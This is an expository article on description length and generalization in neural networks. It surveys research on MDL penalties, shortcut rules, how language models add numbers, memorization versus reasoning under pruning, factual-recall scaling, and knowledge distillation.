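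Abudy and colleagues compared three penalties. L1 is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 is the sum of their squares, as in weight decay. The MDL penalty is the number of bits needed to describe the network, including its units, the functions they apply and the connections between them. Each weight in this description is a fraction with a sign, a numerator and a denominator, so 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) has a longer code than 0.1 (1/10), even though it is smaller.

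Gradient descent can't minimize this bit count, because the count changes in jumps. Abudy and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score best. The table gives the size of the resulting networks in bits, followed by how far their test loss was above the theoretical minimum.

| Task | Perfect network | MDL | L1 | L2 |
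|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

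Under L1 and L2, the networks grew and fitted the training strings better than the perfect network did, but they did worse on the test because they had memorized chance patterns in the training strings. Under MDL, the three smallest networks stayed the same size and the other three shrank by roughly half. The three smallest had come from earlier searches that also used MDL, so this result is weak evidence for them. The networks for nested sums and English are a fairer test because the researchers had built them by hand.

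MDL sometimes left the rule slightly wrong. With two kinds of bracket, it shortened the description of the network by 252 bits and lengthened that of the training data by only 9 bits, but the new network did slightly worse on the test. In the English task, the 414-bit network fitted the training data marginally better than the perfect network, but it gave zero probability to a symbol that could occur. The search may have missed a smaller perfect network, but of the networks it found, the one with the shortest total description was slightly wrong.

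The experiment provides limited evidence about longer strings. Only the tests for aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ deliberately went far past the longest training string. If that string had n = 20, the test covered every n up to 1,020. But the test loss weighted each string by its probability, and strings with n above 20 have a combined probability of less than 0.1 per cent, so they barely affect the loss. A better sign of failure is a network giving zero probability to a correct symbol. The L2 networks did this in both tasks, the L1 networks in one and the MDL networks in neither.

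Abudy and colleagues also tried gradient descent on three of the tasks, starting from perfect or nearly perfect weights. The networks drifted away from the solution with L1, with L2 and with no penalty. Test loss rose to as much as 5 per cent above the minimum with L1 and L2, compared with 1 per cent with no penalty. On the bracket task, L1 and L2 made even the training loss worse, because shrinking the weights reduced accuracy. The researchers used only one penalty strength here, and a weaker one might have done less damage.

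### When the norm tracks description length

Weight decay helped in the grokking experiments because the rule had a smaller norm than the table, but in these tasks reducing the norm moved the network away from the rule. The norm can miss how much information a weight holds. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a network stores the whole of *War and Peace* in the digits after the decimal point of one small weight. L1 and L2 would barely penalize that weight, but the fraction that describes it would be about as long as the novel.

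This trick depends on a weight with almost unlimited precision. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the norm does track description length when every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ. The theorem covers transformers that apply the same block of layers in a loop and have as much memory as they need. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), it gives

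min Σ|wᵢ|ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the minimum is over all such networks that compute f, the wᵢ are the weights, and p is the power used in the norm (1 for L1, 2 for L2). The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. At fixed precision, a weight's value can hold only a few bits, and the rest of its information comes from where it sits in the network. Storing a novel then takes a great many non-zero weights, each of which adds at least δᵖ to the sum.

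Musat's theorem is about the smallest norm a network computing the function could have, which training may not reach. It also holds only in the limit of very complex functions, so it can't be used to tell which of two small rules is simpler. Miller and colleagues used another argument for the norm in their work on grokking. It treats the weights as random draws from a normal distribution, but trained weights may not follow that distribution.

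### Shortcuts that are shorter than the rule

Even a perfect measure of length would not be enough if a wrong rule really is shorter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study this problem. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who proposed regret.) They define an MDL learner as one that returns

f̂ = argmin |f|, over all f that agree with f* on every training input,

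where f* is the true rule and |f| is the length of f in some fixed code. Unlike a learner that minimizes a two-part code, this one has to fit the training data exactly.

Suppose such a learner is trained to recognize strings of the form 0ⁿ1ⁿ on all 31 strings of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 have the right form. A list of those two strings can be shorter than a procedure that checks the pattern, so the learner may return the list, which wrongly rejects 000111. Yang and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it fits the training data and is shorter than the true rule.

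For success outside the training domain, they look for a further property called invariance, which means that the prediction doesn't change when irrelevant parts of the input change. Their example is a language model that evaluates nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). An ordinary model writes all its working in one text and can read everything written so far. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem and passes back only the answer, so it can't see the rest of the calculation while it works out double(2).

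By design, the recursive model gives the same answer to a subproblem wherever it appears. If it has learned to solve a subproblem, it also solves it within much longer calculations, but it is not guaranteed to solve subproblems that were absent from its training data. The ordinary model could learn the same rule, but it might find a shorter one that uses the surrounding text. Yang and colleagues prove that any such shorter rule gives a wrong answer to at least one training subproblem when that subproblem appears alone, despite answering it correctly in its original surroundings. If the rule answered every training subproblem correctly alone, it would fit the training data without the surrounding text. It would then be a rule of the restricted kind, and it could not be shorter than the shortest of them.

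To test this, they trained transformers of about 10 million parameters on calculations with up to 595 tokens of written working. The table shows how often each kind of model got the final answer right as the working grew longer.

| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
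| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The ordinary model may collapse for a simpler reason than relying on shortcuts. These transformers learn a separate set of numbers for each position in the text, and training on short texts never adjusts the numbers for later positions. The recursive model mostly avoids this problem because its texts stay short.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Yang and colleagues arranged the training data so that the answer always matched something else in the working. In one case, the task was to compute z⁴ + y modulo 10, where z was the result of a long calculation, and they chose y so that the answer was always z. If z was 3, for example, then z⁴ was 81, which is 1 modulo 10, so y was 2. The ordinary model could copy z from its working, but the recursive model had only z⁴ and y when it computed the answer. When y was random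 in the test, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100 to 7 per cent, and it answered z in 92.7 per cent of cases. The recursive model still got 87.3 per cent right.

Across six planted shortcuts, the ordinary model scored at most 15 per cent in the test, while the recursive model scored at least 86 per cent. In designs that Yang and colleagues left out of the comparison, the recursive model's input contained enough information to reconstruct the shortcut, so the model could learn it too. Restricting the input therefore helps only if it hides the misleading information, which the designer has to identify in advance. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the description lengths of the trained networks, so although the results show that the ordinary models followed shortcuts, it remains a conjecture that they did so because the shortcuts were shorter.

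### Shortest in which language?

The main theoretical objection to these arguments is that a rule's length depends on the language used to describe it. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can exceed the difference in length between two short rules.

Suppose a network has to judge whether a string contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A wrong rule checks only whether the two numbers end in the same digit. It still gives the correct answer for every string of fewer than ten brackets, because different numbers that end in the same digit differ by at least ten. It first fails at ten brackets, where it accepts a string of ten opening brackets.

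Now imagine a dialect of Python with one extra operator, `~`, which is true when two numbers end in the same digit.

| Rule | Python | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| a and b are equal | `a==b` (32 bits) | `a==b` (32 bits) |
| a and b end in the same digit | `a%10==b%10` (80 bits) | `a~b` (24 bits) |

After training on strings of fewer than ten brackets, an MDL learner choosing between these rules would pick the correct one in Python and the wrong one in the dialect. More strings of the same lengths would not change its choice. The invariance theorem still holds, because adding a definition of `~` translates the dialect into Python. But the formula in that definition takes 80 bits, which is more than the difference between the two rules in either language (48 bits in Python and 8 in the dialect).

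Real networks have primitives like this one. The five-parameter adding network places the digits around a circle, so it drops the tens without an extra mechanism. Abudy and colleagues let their search use the remainder after division by 3 as a ready-made function in the task with two kinds of bracket, and the remainder after division by 4 for nested sums, because the perfect networks used these functions. Without them, the same solutions would have had longer descriptions. The choice to write weights as fractions also affects description length, since 1/10 is short as a fraction but has no exact finite form in binary.

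In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used the invariance theorem to design description lengths for transformers. With enough computing resources, these description lengths come within a constant of the best possible compression for any dataset. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex, and that real datasets are finite.

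One reply to the objection is that in practice nobody chooses the language freely. A network's architecture determines which operations are simple for it to express, and its training procedure determines which combinations of them are easy to learn. For a given network, one of the two bracket rules is simpler, whatever their lengths in Python. Musat cites a related proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues (2026) to measure a program's length relative to the information already available.

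This reply makes "shortest" less arbitrary, but the shortest rule in a fixed language can still be the wrong one. Yang and colleagues trained two transformers of the same design on the same expressions, varying only which text each could access, and the two learned different rules. In their theory, restricting access amounts to changing the language, because a rule that relies on hidden text can no longer be described. Training may also miss the shortest rule in any given language. On an algorithmic task, Shaw and colleagues' measure favoured a hand-built network that generalized well, but standard training from random weights did not find such a solution.

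Researchers usually can't work out in advance how long a rule's description is under a given architecture and training method, so they have to infer it from what trained networks do on unfamiliar inputs. In the bracket task, testing the network on ten opening brackets would show which of the two rules it had learned, while measuring its size might not.

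## Which abilities of language models look like tables, and which like rules?

A language model uses one set of weights to recite a famous speech, name the capital of Peru, add two numbers and work out whether "true and not false" is true. Some of these abilities need a separate entry for each answer, while others could use general steps. A description length for the whole model covers all of these abilities at once, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds. Researchers have looked for the difference by deleting selected parts of the weights, tracing single calculations, and comparing models of different sizes and dates.

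### Separating memorized text by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the parts of a model's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move. Moving a distance t from the trained weights in a direction with curvature h raises the loss by about ½ht². A direction is called sharp if h is large, so that even a small move raises the loss substantially, and flat if h is close to zero, so that the weights can move a long way with little effect on the loss.

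Their main language model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public, so they could check what it had memorized. A full table of curvatures for 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. They therefore used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one grid of weights at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of ordinary text through the model. For a grid W, record the signals a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each output.
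2. Average aaᵀ and ggᵀ over all the text, which gives two square tables. Find the main directions of each: v₁, v₂ and so on for the inputs, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and u₁, u₂ and so on for the outputs, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on.
3. Rewrite the grid as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. Each component responds to input along vⱼ and produces output along uᵢ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ, which is large if text often produces that input and the loss is sensitive to that output.
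4. Keep the sharpest components until they account for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

They applied this in three of the model's 32 layers, to the parts that process each position in the text separately. The calculation doesn't require a list of memorized passages, but they used one to choose the layers.

Earlier research found that the loss on a memorized example is unusually sharp, meaning that it rises steeply when the weights that store the example move. Memorized text can still lie in the flat components because K-FAC averages curvature over all the text. Suppose a direction serves one passage in a million, with a curvature of 1,000 for that passage and zero for the others. Its average curvature is 0.001. A direction that helps a little with every passage, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average curvature of 1, a thousand times as high. Memorized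 passages mostly use different directions, so each of those directions is flat on average, while the directions of a shared mechanism stay sharp.

The local learning coefficient, like DeMoss and colleagues' coarse-graining, depends on the average loss, so it can largely miss information that helps predict only one passage in a million.

The clearest check came from an image classifier, because Merullo and colleagues had given random labels to 10 per cent of its training images and so knew exactly what it had memorized. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6 per cent of those images and the true label for 10.5 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 3.5 and 66.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had evidently learned a general way to recognize the mislabelled images and stored their random labels as exceptions, most of which the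 edit removed.

### What the edit does to a language model

To measure recitation in OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues collected training passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. The edit cut exact recitation of these passages from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. On 512 historical quotations not used to tune the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method, which trains a model to forget a given list of passages, did nearly as well on similar passages but left the model reciting 60 per cent of the quotations.

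The effect on other abilities varied widely.

| Ability | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit harmed recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. Accuracy on frequent relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 per cent. The edited model also needed about 0.26 more bits to encode each token of unseen text, so the deleted components had contributed to more than recitation.

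The damage to arithmetic was specific. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same working as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On a set of difficult exam questions, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent.

The model had not necessarily been looking up its sums. Merullo and colleagues warn that rarely used directions may instead hold precise and sophisticated structure. A component is flat if few texts depend on it, so an exact adding mechanism would be flat if ordinary text seldom needed it. Even a small error also makes a sum wrong. Curvature measures how widely a component is used, which is a reasonable guide to recitation but can't distinguish a specialized table from a specialized rule.

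### How language models add

Researchers who inspected the calculation directly have described it in several different ways. Nikankin and colleagues, who proposed the bag of heuristics, tested it by switching neurons off. Removing every neuron of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy stayed above zero because other heuristics still contributed to the right answer. When they removed the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a particular problem, accuracy fell almost to zero. They also checked saved copies of Pythia-6.9B for a change of mechanism like the one in grokking, but heuristics already explained most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that was good at it, and they built up gradually from there.

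Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models and found something closer to an algorithm. They asked three models to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent of the sums right. Inside them, a number a is well described by nine values: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix, because the number moves along a line while going round several circles. The circle for T = 10 records the last digit, and the one for T = 2 records whether the number is odd or even.

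In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attention brings the two helices together at the end of the problem. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, which later layers convert into an answer. To test whether the model uses this shape, the researchers replaced its internal state for one number with the fitted helix. The helix restored the right answer's score about 86 per cent as much as the true internal state did. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The researchers did not find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities like those in the modular-addition network, and they accept that the helix may be only one of several methods the models use together.

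The two descriptions overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds when the first number is even is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' classification, but it also responds to the number's position on the circle with period 2. The remaining disagreement is whether such neurons form a coherent method. Nikankin and colleagues say periodic features are only part of a larger collection.

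A different kind of question provides evidence for a coherent method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, help with this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account from the company where several of the researchers work, explains that the neurons add separately on each circle, which represents the remainder after division by a particular number. For 6 + 8, the result is 0 on the circle for 2, and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10.

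Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying internal signals from one problem into another. When they copied the signal for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and when they copied the signal for six months after August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, which is consistent with the model using circles, because numbers 100 apart fall on the same point of every circle whose period divides 100. The researchers could also steer the model by moving the signal around the circles, but only when they made the signal about ten times stronger than normal, so the circles may not be the whole mechanism.

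The shared adding mechanism works on more questions than the model answers correctly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the same model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3 per cent of questions with sums up to 96. Feucht and colleagues found that the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month, which a test of the final answers alone would have missed. When they took questions the model got wrong and copied the signal into an ordinary sum, it produced the right total in 63 per cent of cases. For twenty months after October, the tenth month, the right total is 30.

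### A rough sum and a table of last digits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a similar combination in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced its calculations by replacing parts of the model with 30 million units that are easier to interpret, then checked the results by intervening on the original model. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits and gives a final 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

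The path for last digits works like a small table of at most 100 entries, which take about 330 bits. The estimate is general but imprecise. Similarly, the helix's short periods fix the last digit, while the line and the period of 100 give the approximate size. This mix of table and rule explains why researchers find both narrow, table-like neurons and a method that works for sums the model probably never memorized.

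This method also has a limit, because the estimate must be within 5 of the true sum to pick out one number with the right last digit. That is an accuracy of 5 per cent for a sum near 100, but five parts in a million for a sum near a million. The same table of last digits would work for larger numbers, but the estimate would be too imprecise, so the model would need more stored digits or a procedure that works through the columns. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models read each number as a single token, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might learn a different method.

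Asking the model how it adds doesn't reveal its method. When asked about 36 + 59, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the textbook method, but tracing showed that it used a different one. But tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs simplify what the model does.

### Errors on long sums

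A model that succeeds on short sums and fails on long ones may seem to lack an algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that it may be running the right algorithm imprecisely. In their account, attention gives slightly wrong weights to the many similar tokens in a long problem, the errors accumulate, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. This leads to a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, the noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

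accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the problem. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent at length 20, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. A sudden collapse can therefore come from a small, constant source of noise.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on three models that write out their working, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, including cases where the prompt spelled out the algorithm, but failed completely in one case. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. A good fit doesn't show how a model gets its answers, because the formula describes only how often they are right. But it weakens the argument that a model hasn't learned a rule if it fails on long inputs.

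### What pruning and quantization damage first

Pruning deletes weights or components, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Merullo and colleagues' edit is a form of pruning, and models compressed by other methods that try to keep the average loss low probably lose abilities in the same order. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), had already used curvature to find the weights a network could best do without. Such methods tend to remove what only a few inputs depend on, such as rare facts and memorized passages, and keep what most inputs share.

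Merullo and colleagues also tried a cruder form of pruning that ignores the training text and removes the weakest directions in a grid of weights. With a similar loss of general performance, it reduced exact recitation of training passages to 3.0 per cent and of quotations to 17.5 per cent, almost the same as the edit based on curvature. The two methods differed more in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, which still recited 39.6 per cent of the quotations after the cruder pruning and 27.7 per cent after the curvature edit. The researchers had chosen the settings of both methods to suppress recitation, so it is unsurprising that recitation failed first. The contrast between arithmetic and logical reasoning is better evidence, because they did not tune the edit to produce it.

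Quantization affects every weight, so the same order need not apply. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models can still store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after quantization. Weights usually have 16 or 32 bits each, so they can be rounded a lot before the facts no longer fit. But a model that stores 2 bits per parameter must lose some facts if each weight is cut to 1 bit.

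Rules can be more fragile than tables under rounding. The adding network whose weights were set by hand, for example, needs 64-bit arithmetic, while a table whose entries are far apart could survive much rougher rounding. An ability that survives pruning probably relies on widely shared components, but surviving quantization mainly shows that the ability tolerates imprecise weights.

### Factual recall as a measure of size

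If each fact needs its own entry, larger models should recall more facts, and better training methods should not remove the need for space. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as what year an obscure museum opened. Even someone who can narrow the date to a range of 500 years needs about 9 bits to specify the year. Li used a ranked series of reference models to sort the questions into seven tiers of difficulty. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answers it and the next model down does not. The hardest tier contains the questions that none of the models could answer.

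Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Some of this relationship results from Li selecting questions that larger reference models could answer and smaller ones could not, but the fit was almost as good for models left out of the calculation.

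Other results also fit the idea that models store facts as separate entries. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted factual recall better than the number used per token, as expected if the facts were spread over all of them. Letting models reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average and nothing in the hardest tier. Knowing one fact about something also did not mean knowing the others. For the most prominent places and institutions, models got the name right 73 per cent of the time but the founding year only 47 per cent of the time. Li suggests that a model learns a fact only if its training text states that fact often enough.

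Li also used the trend to estimate the sizes of closed models, but these estimates are much less reliable. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the first version of the study had raised negative scores to zero, despite stating otherwise, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, changed the scoring, and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals add to the uncertainty, because a low score may mean that a model is cautious rather than small. In one of the harder tiers, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15 per cent.

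### The falling size needed for reasoning

Performance on many other tests has improved quickly without any increase in size. Xiao and colleagues (2024) called this the Densing Law. They defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it has. In 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the work gives 3.5 months. At that rate, the size needed for a fixed score would fall tenfold in about a year.

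To see whether factual recall follows the same pattern, Li fitted

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀N + β₂m,

where A is accuracy, N is the number of parameters and m is the release date in months. The coefficient β₂ gives the monthly improvement among models of the same size. If the Densing Law applied to these questions, it would be about 1.3 percentage points. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it was 0.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The result also held up when Sturb and LawrenceC checked the first version of the study, including when they compared models only within the same family. They point out that the Densing Law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts, so this result limits the law's scope without refuting it.

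Li ran the same calculation on the scores that developers had published for four standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Models | Monthly gain at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 30 | 1.99 points |

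The gains are largest on questions that require the most reasoning. Li concludes that models have learned to fit procedures into fewer parameters but can't do the same with facts. One would expect this if reasoning relied on rules and factual recall on tables, and it agrees with the order of damage in Merullo and colleagues' experiment.

### Other explanations for the trend

A small table of answers can be enough to do well on a benchmark, so fitting an ability into a smaller model is weaker evidence of a rule than it may seem. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions with four options each, so its answer key takes about 400 bits. Recognizing the questions would take more, but still a negligible part of what a model with a billion parameters can store. If the questions or close copies of them leaked into the training text, scores could rise through memorization alone, with no increase in model size.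 Newer models have had more opportunity to train on leaked questions, so leakage would look like steady progress.

Better data could also produce the pattern. If developers replaced obscure web pages with textbooks and worked solutions, models of the same size would do better in exams and no better on the founding dates of museums, even if they stored both kinds of knowledge just as efficiently as before. One reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's post similarly suggested that obscure knowledge may not be worth training on. The limit on bits per parameter means that a model can't hold unlimited facts, but a flat trend doesn't show that models have reached that limit.

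Distillation is another possible cause, since a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. This would explain how the small model acquired an ability, but not what form the ability takes. A small model that can answer new questions still needs a mechanism that fits in its weights. If it has only copied the large model's answers to familiar kinds of question, its benchmark score exaggerates what it has learned.

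More recent models also tend to write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which increases computation without adding parameters. Some of the gain at a fixed size may therefore come from running a procedure for longer rather than from storing it more compactly in the weights. This explanation still gives some support to the idea that models learn rules, because extra steps help a model that has a procedure to follow but do little for one that has to recall a date.

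Testing a model on questions written after its training ensures that it hasn't seen their exact wording, but it may still have seen problems of the same type. A more direct test would keep the task the same and extend its range, for example by finding the smallest model that can add numbers of 5, 10, 20 and 40 digits under the same training conditions. If the required size kept growing, that would suggest tables or heuristics, while levelling off would suggest a rule, although the longest sums might still need greater precision.

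## What does it show when a smaller network can copy a larger one?

In distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers use it to make small models that perform nearly as well as large ones. If a student with a tenth of the parameters gives the same answers as its teacher, it is partly right to conclude that the teacher's behaviour had a short description, but this doesn't imply that the teacher was applying a rule.

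### What a teacher's outputs contain

A teacher's output gives a probability for every possible answer, whereas a label names only one. If a teacher gives a photograph 90 per cent for cat, 9 for dog and 1 for lorry, the label is only "cat", but the probabilities also show that the animal looks a little like a dog. With 100 possible answers, a label holds at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A full set of probabilities contains 99 independent numbers, which take up to 792 bits at eight bits each.

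Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, describe the standard method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015. The student minimizes

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_teacher,

where L_label is the ordinary loss on the true labels, α sets the balance, and

L_teacher = −τ² Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ.

Here pⱼ and qⱼ are the softened probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer j. Softening divides each network's scores by a temperature τ before converting them into probabilities, which brings the probabilities closer together. At τ = 4, teacher probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent become 53, 30 and 17 per cent, so the student has to match the unlikely answers as well as the likely one.

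These extra numbers can even reveal how the teacher works. In the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues examined, the 113 scores for any one sum are a mixture of five waves, so those scores are enough to identify the five frequencies. The correct answer alone contains no information about them. So a student may learn from few examples because each one contains a lot of information from the teacher, even if the task isn't simple.

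### What follows from a good copy

Suppose the student takes |S| bits to describe, and its top answer differs from the teacher's on a fraction d of N inputs. Someone who has the inputs can reconstruct the teacher's answers from the student and a list of corrections, which together take about

|S| + N × [H(d) + d log₂(C − 1)]

bits. C is the number of possible answers, and H(d) = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d) is the cost per input of marking where the two networks differ. With 100 possible answers and d = 0.14, the corrections take 1.5 bits per input, compared with 6.6 for a plain list of answers. That is a large saving, but the corrections still grow with the number of inputs, as a table does. Only a perfect match removes them.

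The total limits the complexity of the teacher's function on those inputs, but not of the mechanism inside the teacher. For example, the teacher could be a complete lookup table for addition modulo 113. A small transformer trained on the table's answers could grok and learn the trigonometric method, which would make it a compact copy even though the teacher only looks up answers.

A smaller network that matches a larger one on every tested input may still differ from it on others. If a large network that adds ten-digit numbers has stored a wrong answer for one pair, a smaller network trained and tested on random sums could match it on every test without copying that error.

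Stanton and colleagues point out that a small network may be able to represent a solution that it can't learn from the training data alone. The teacher's size may have made that solution easier to find, so a small student's success doesn't show that the teacher's extra parameters stored a lookup table.

### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues measured how often a student network's top answer matched its teacher's. In their easiest case, the teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and it recognized about 85 per cent of new ones. Given enough images to learn from, a student of the same design agreed with the teacher on more than 99 per cent of new digits, so it had copied most of the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

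The results were much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes. A student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80 per cent of new images, even with 50,000 extra synthetic images to learn from. In further attempts with a group of five networks as the teacher, the best agreement was 86 per cent.

Even these figures overstate the copying, because two accurate networks agree on many images even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. If one network is right on 95 per cent of inputs and another on 75 per cent, they must agree on at least 70 per cent. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained students on a different teacher, and those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

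The students had enough capacity to match the teacher exactly, since they could have held its weights. In one experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on only 83 per cent of the images it had trained on, even after 5,000 passes through them. When the researchers started the student from a mixture of 37.5 per cent teacher weights and 62.5 per cent random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent. With 25 per cent teacher weights or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. A student's failure to copy its teacher is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's function is complex.

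A small model that matches a large one's benchmark score may have learned a different function. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, on small image datasets, students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, although agreement was never complete. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between agreement and performance, and on two sets of arithmetic problems the students that agreed more did worse.

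### Learning a rule from a teacher that has grokked

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, tested whether a network that has grokked can help another to generalize from less data. Their teacher was a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 35 per cent of the pairs, or about 4,470. The student had to learn addition modulo 107. It failed to generalize from 25 per cent of the pairs on its own, but with the teacher's help it generalized from 25 per cent and also from 20 per cent, or about 2,290 pairs. Networks trained on 20 per cent without a teacher had still not generalized after 30,000 steps, whether or not weight decay was used. The results for subtraction were similar.

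The remainders after division by 113 and by 107 differ for about half of the pairs, so the student could not simply copy the teacher's answers. Each input listed the two numbers, then the operator, then the modulus. The student learned to match the teacher's outputs at the operator, before either network had read the modulus, and learned the correct answers from the labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that the student acquired a general representation of the operation from the teacher, but they didn't examine the student's internal workings to identify it.

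The experiment shows that a teacher's guidance can be enough for a network to learn a rule that it doesn't learn on its own. It doesn't show that the rule needs less data than researchers had thought, because the student benefited indirectly from the 4,470 pairs used to train the teacher. DeMoss and colleagues' networks had learned addition modulo 113 from about 20 per cent of the pairs without a teacher, so the threshold here depends on the training method and the time allowed. The students trained without weight decay generalized while their weight norms rose, which is further evidence that grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

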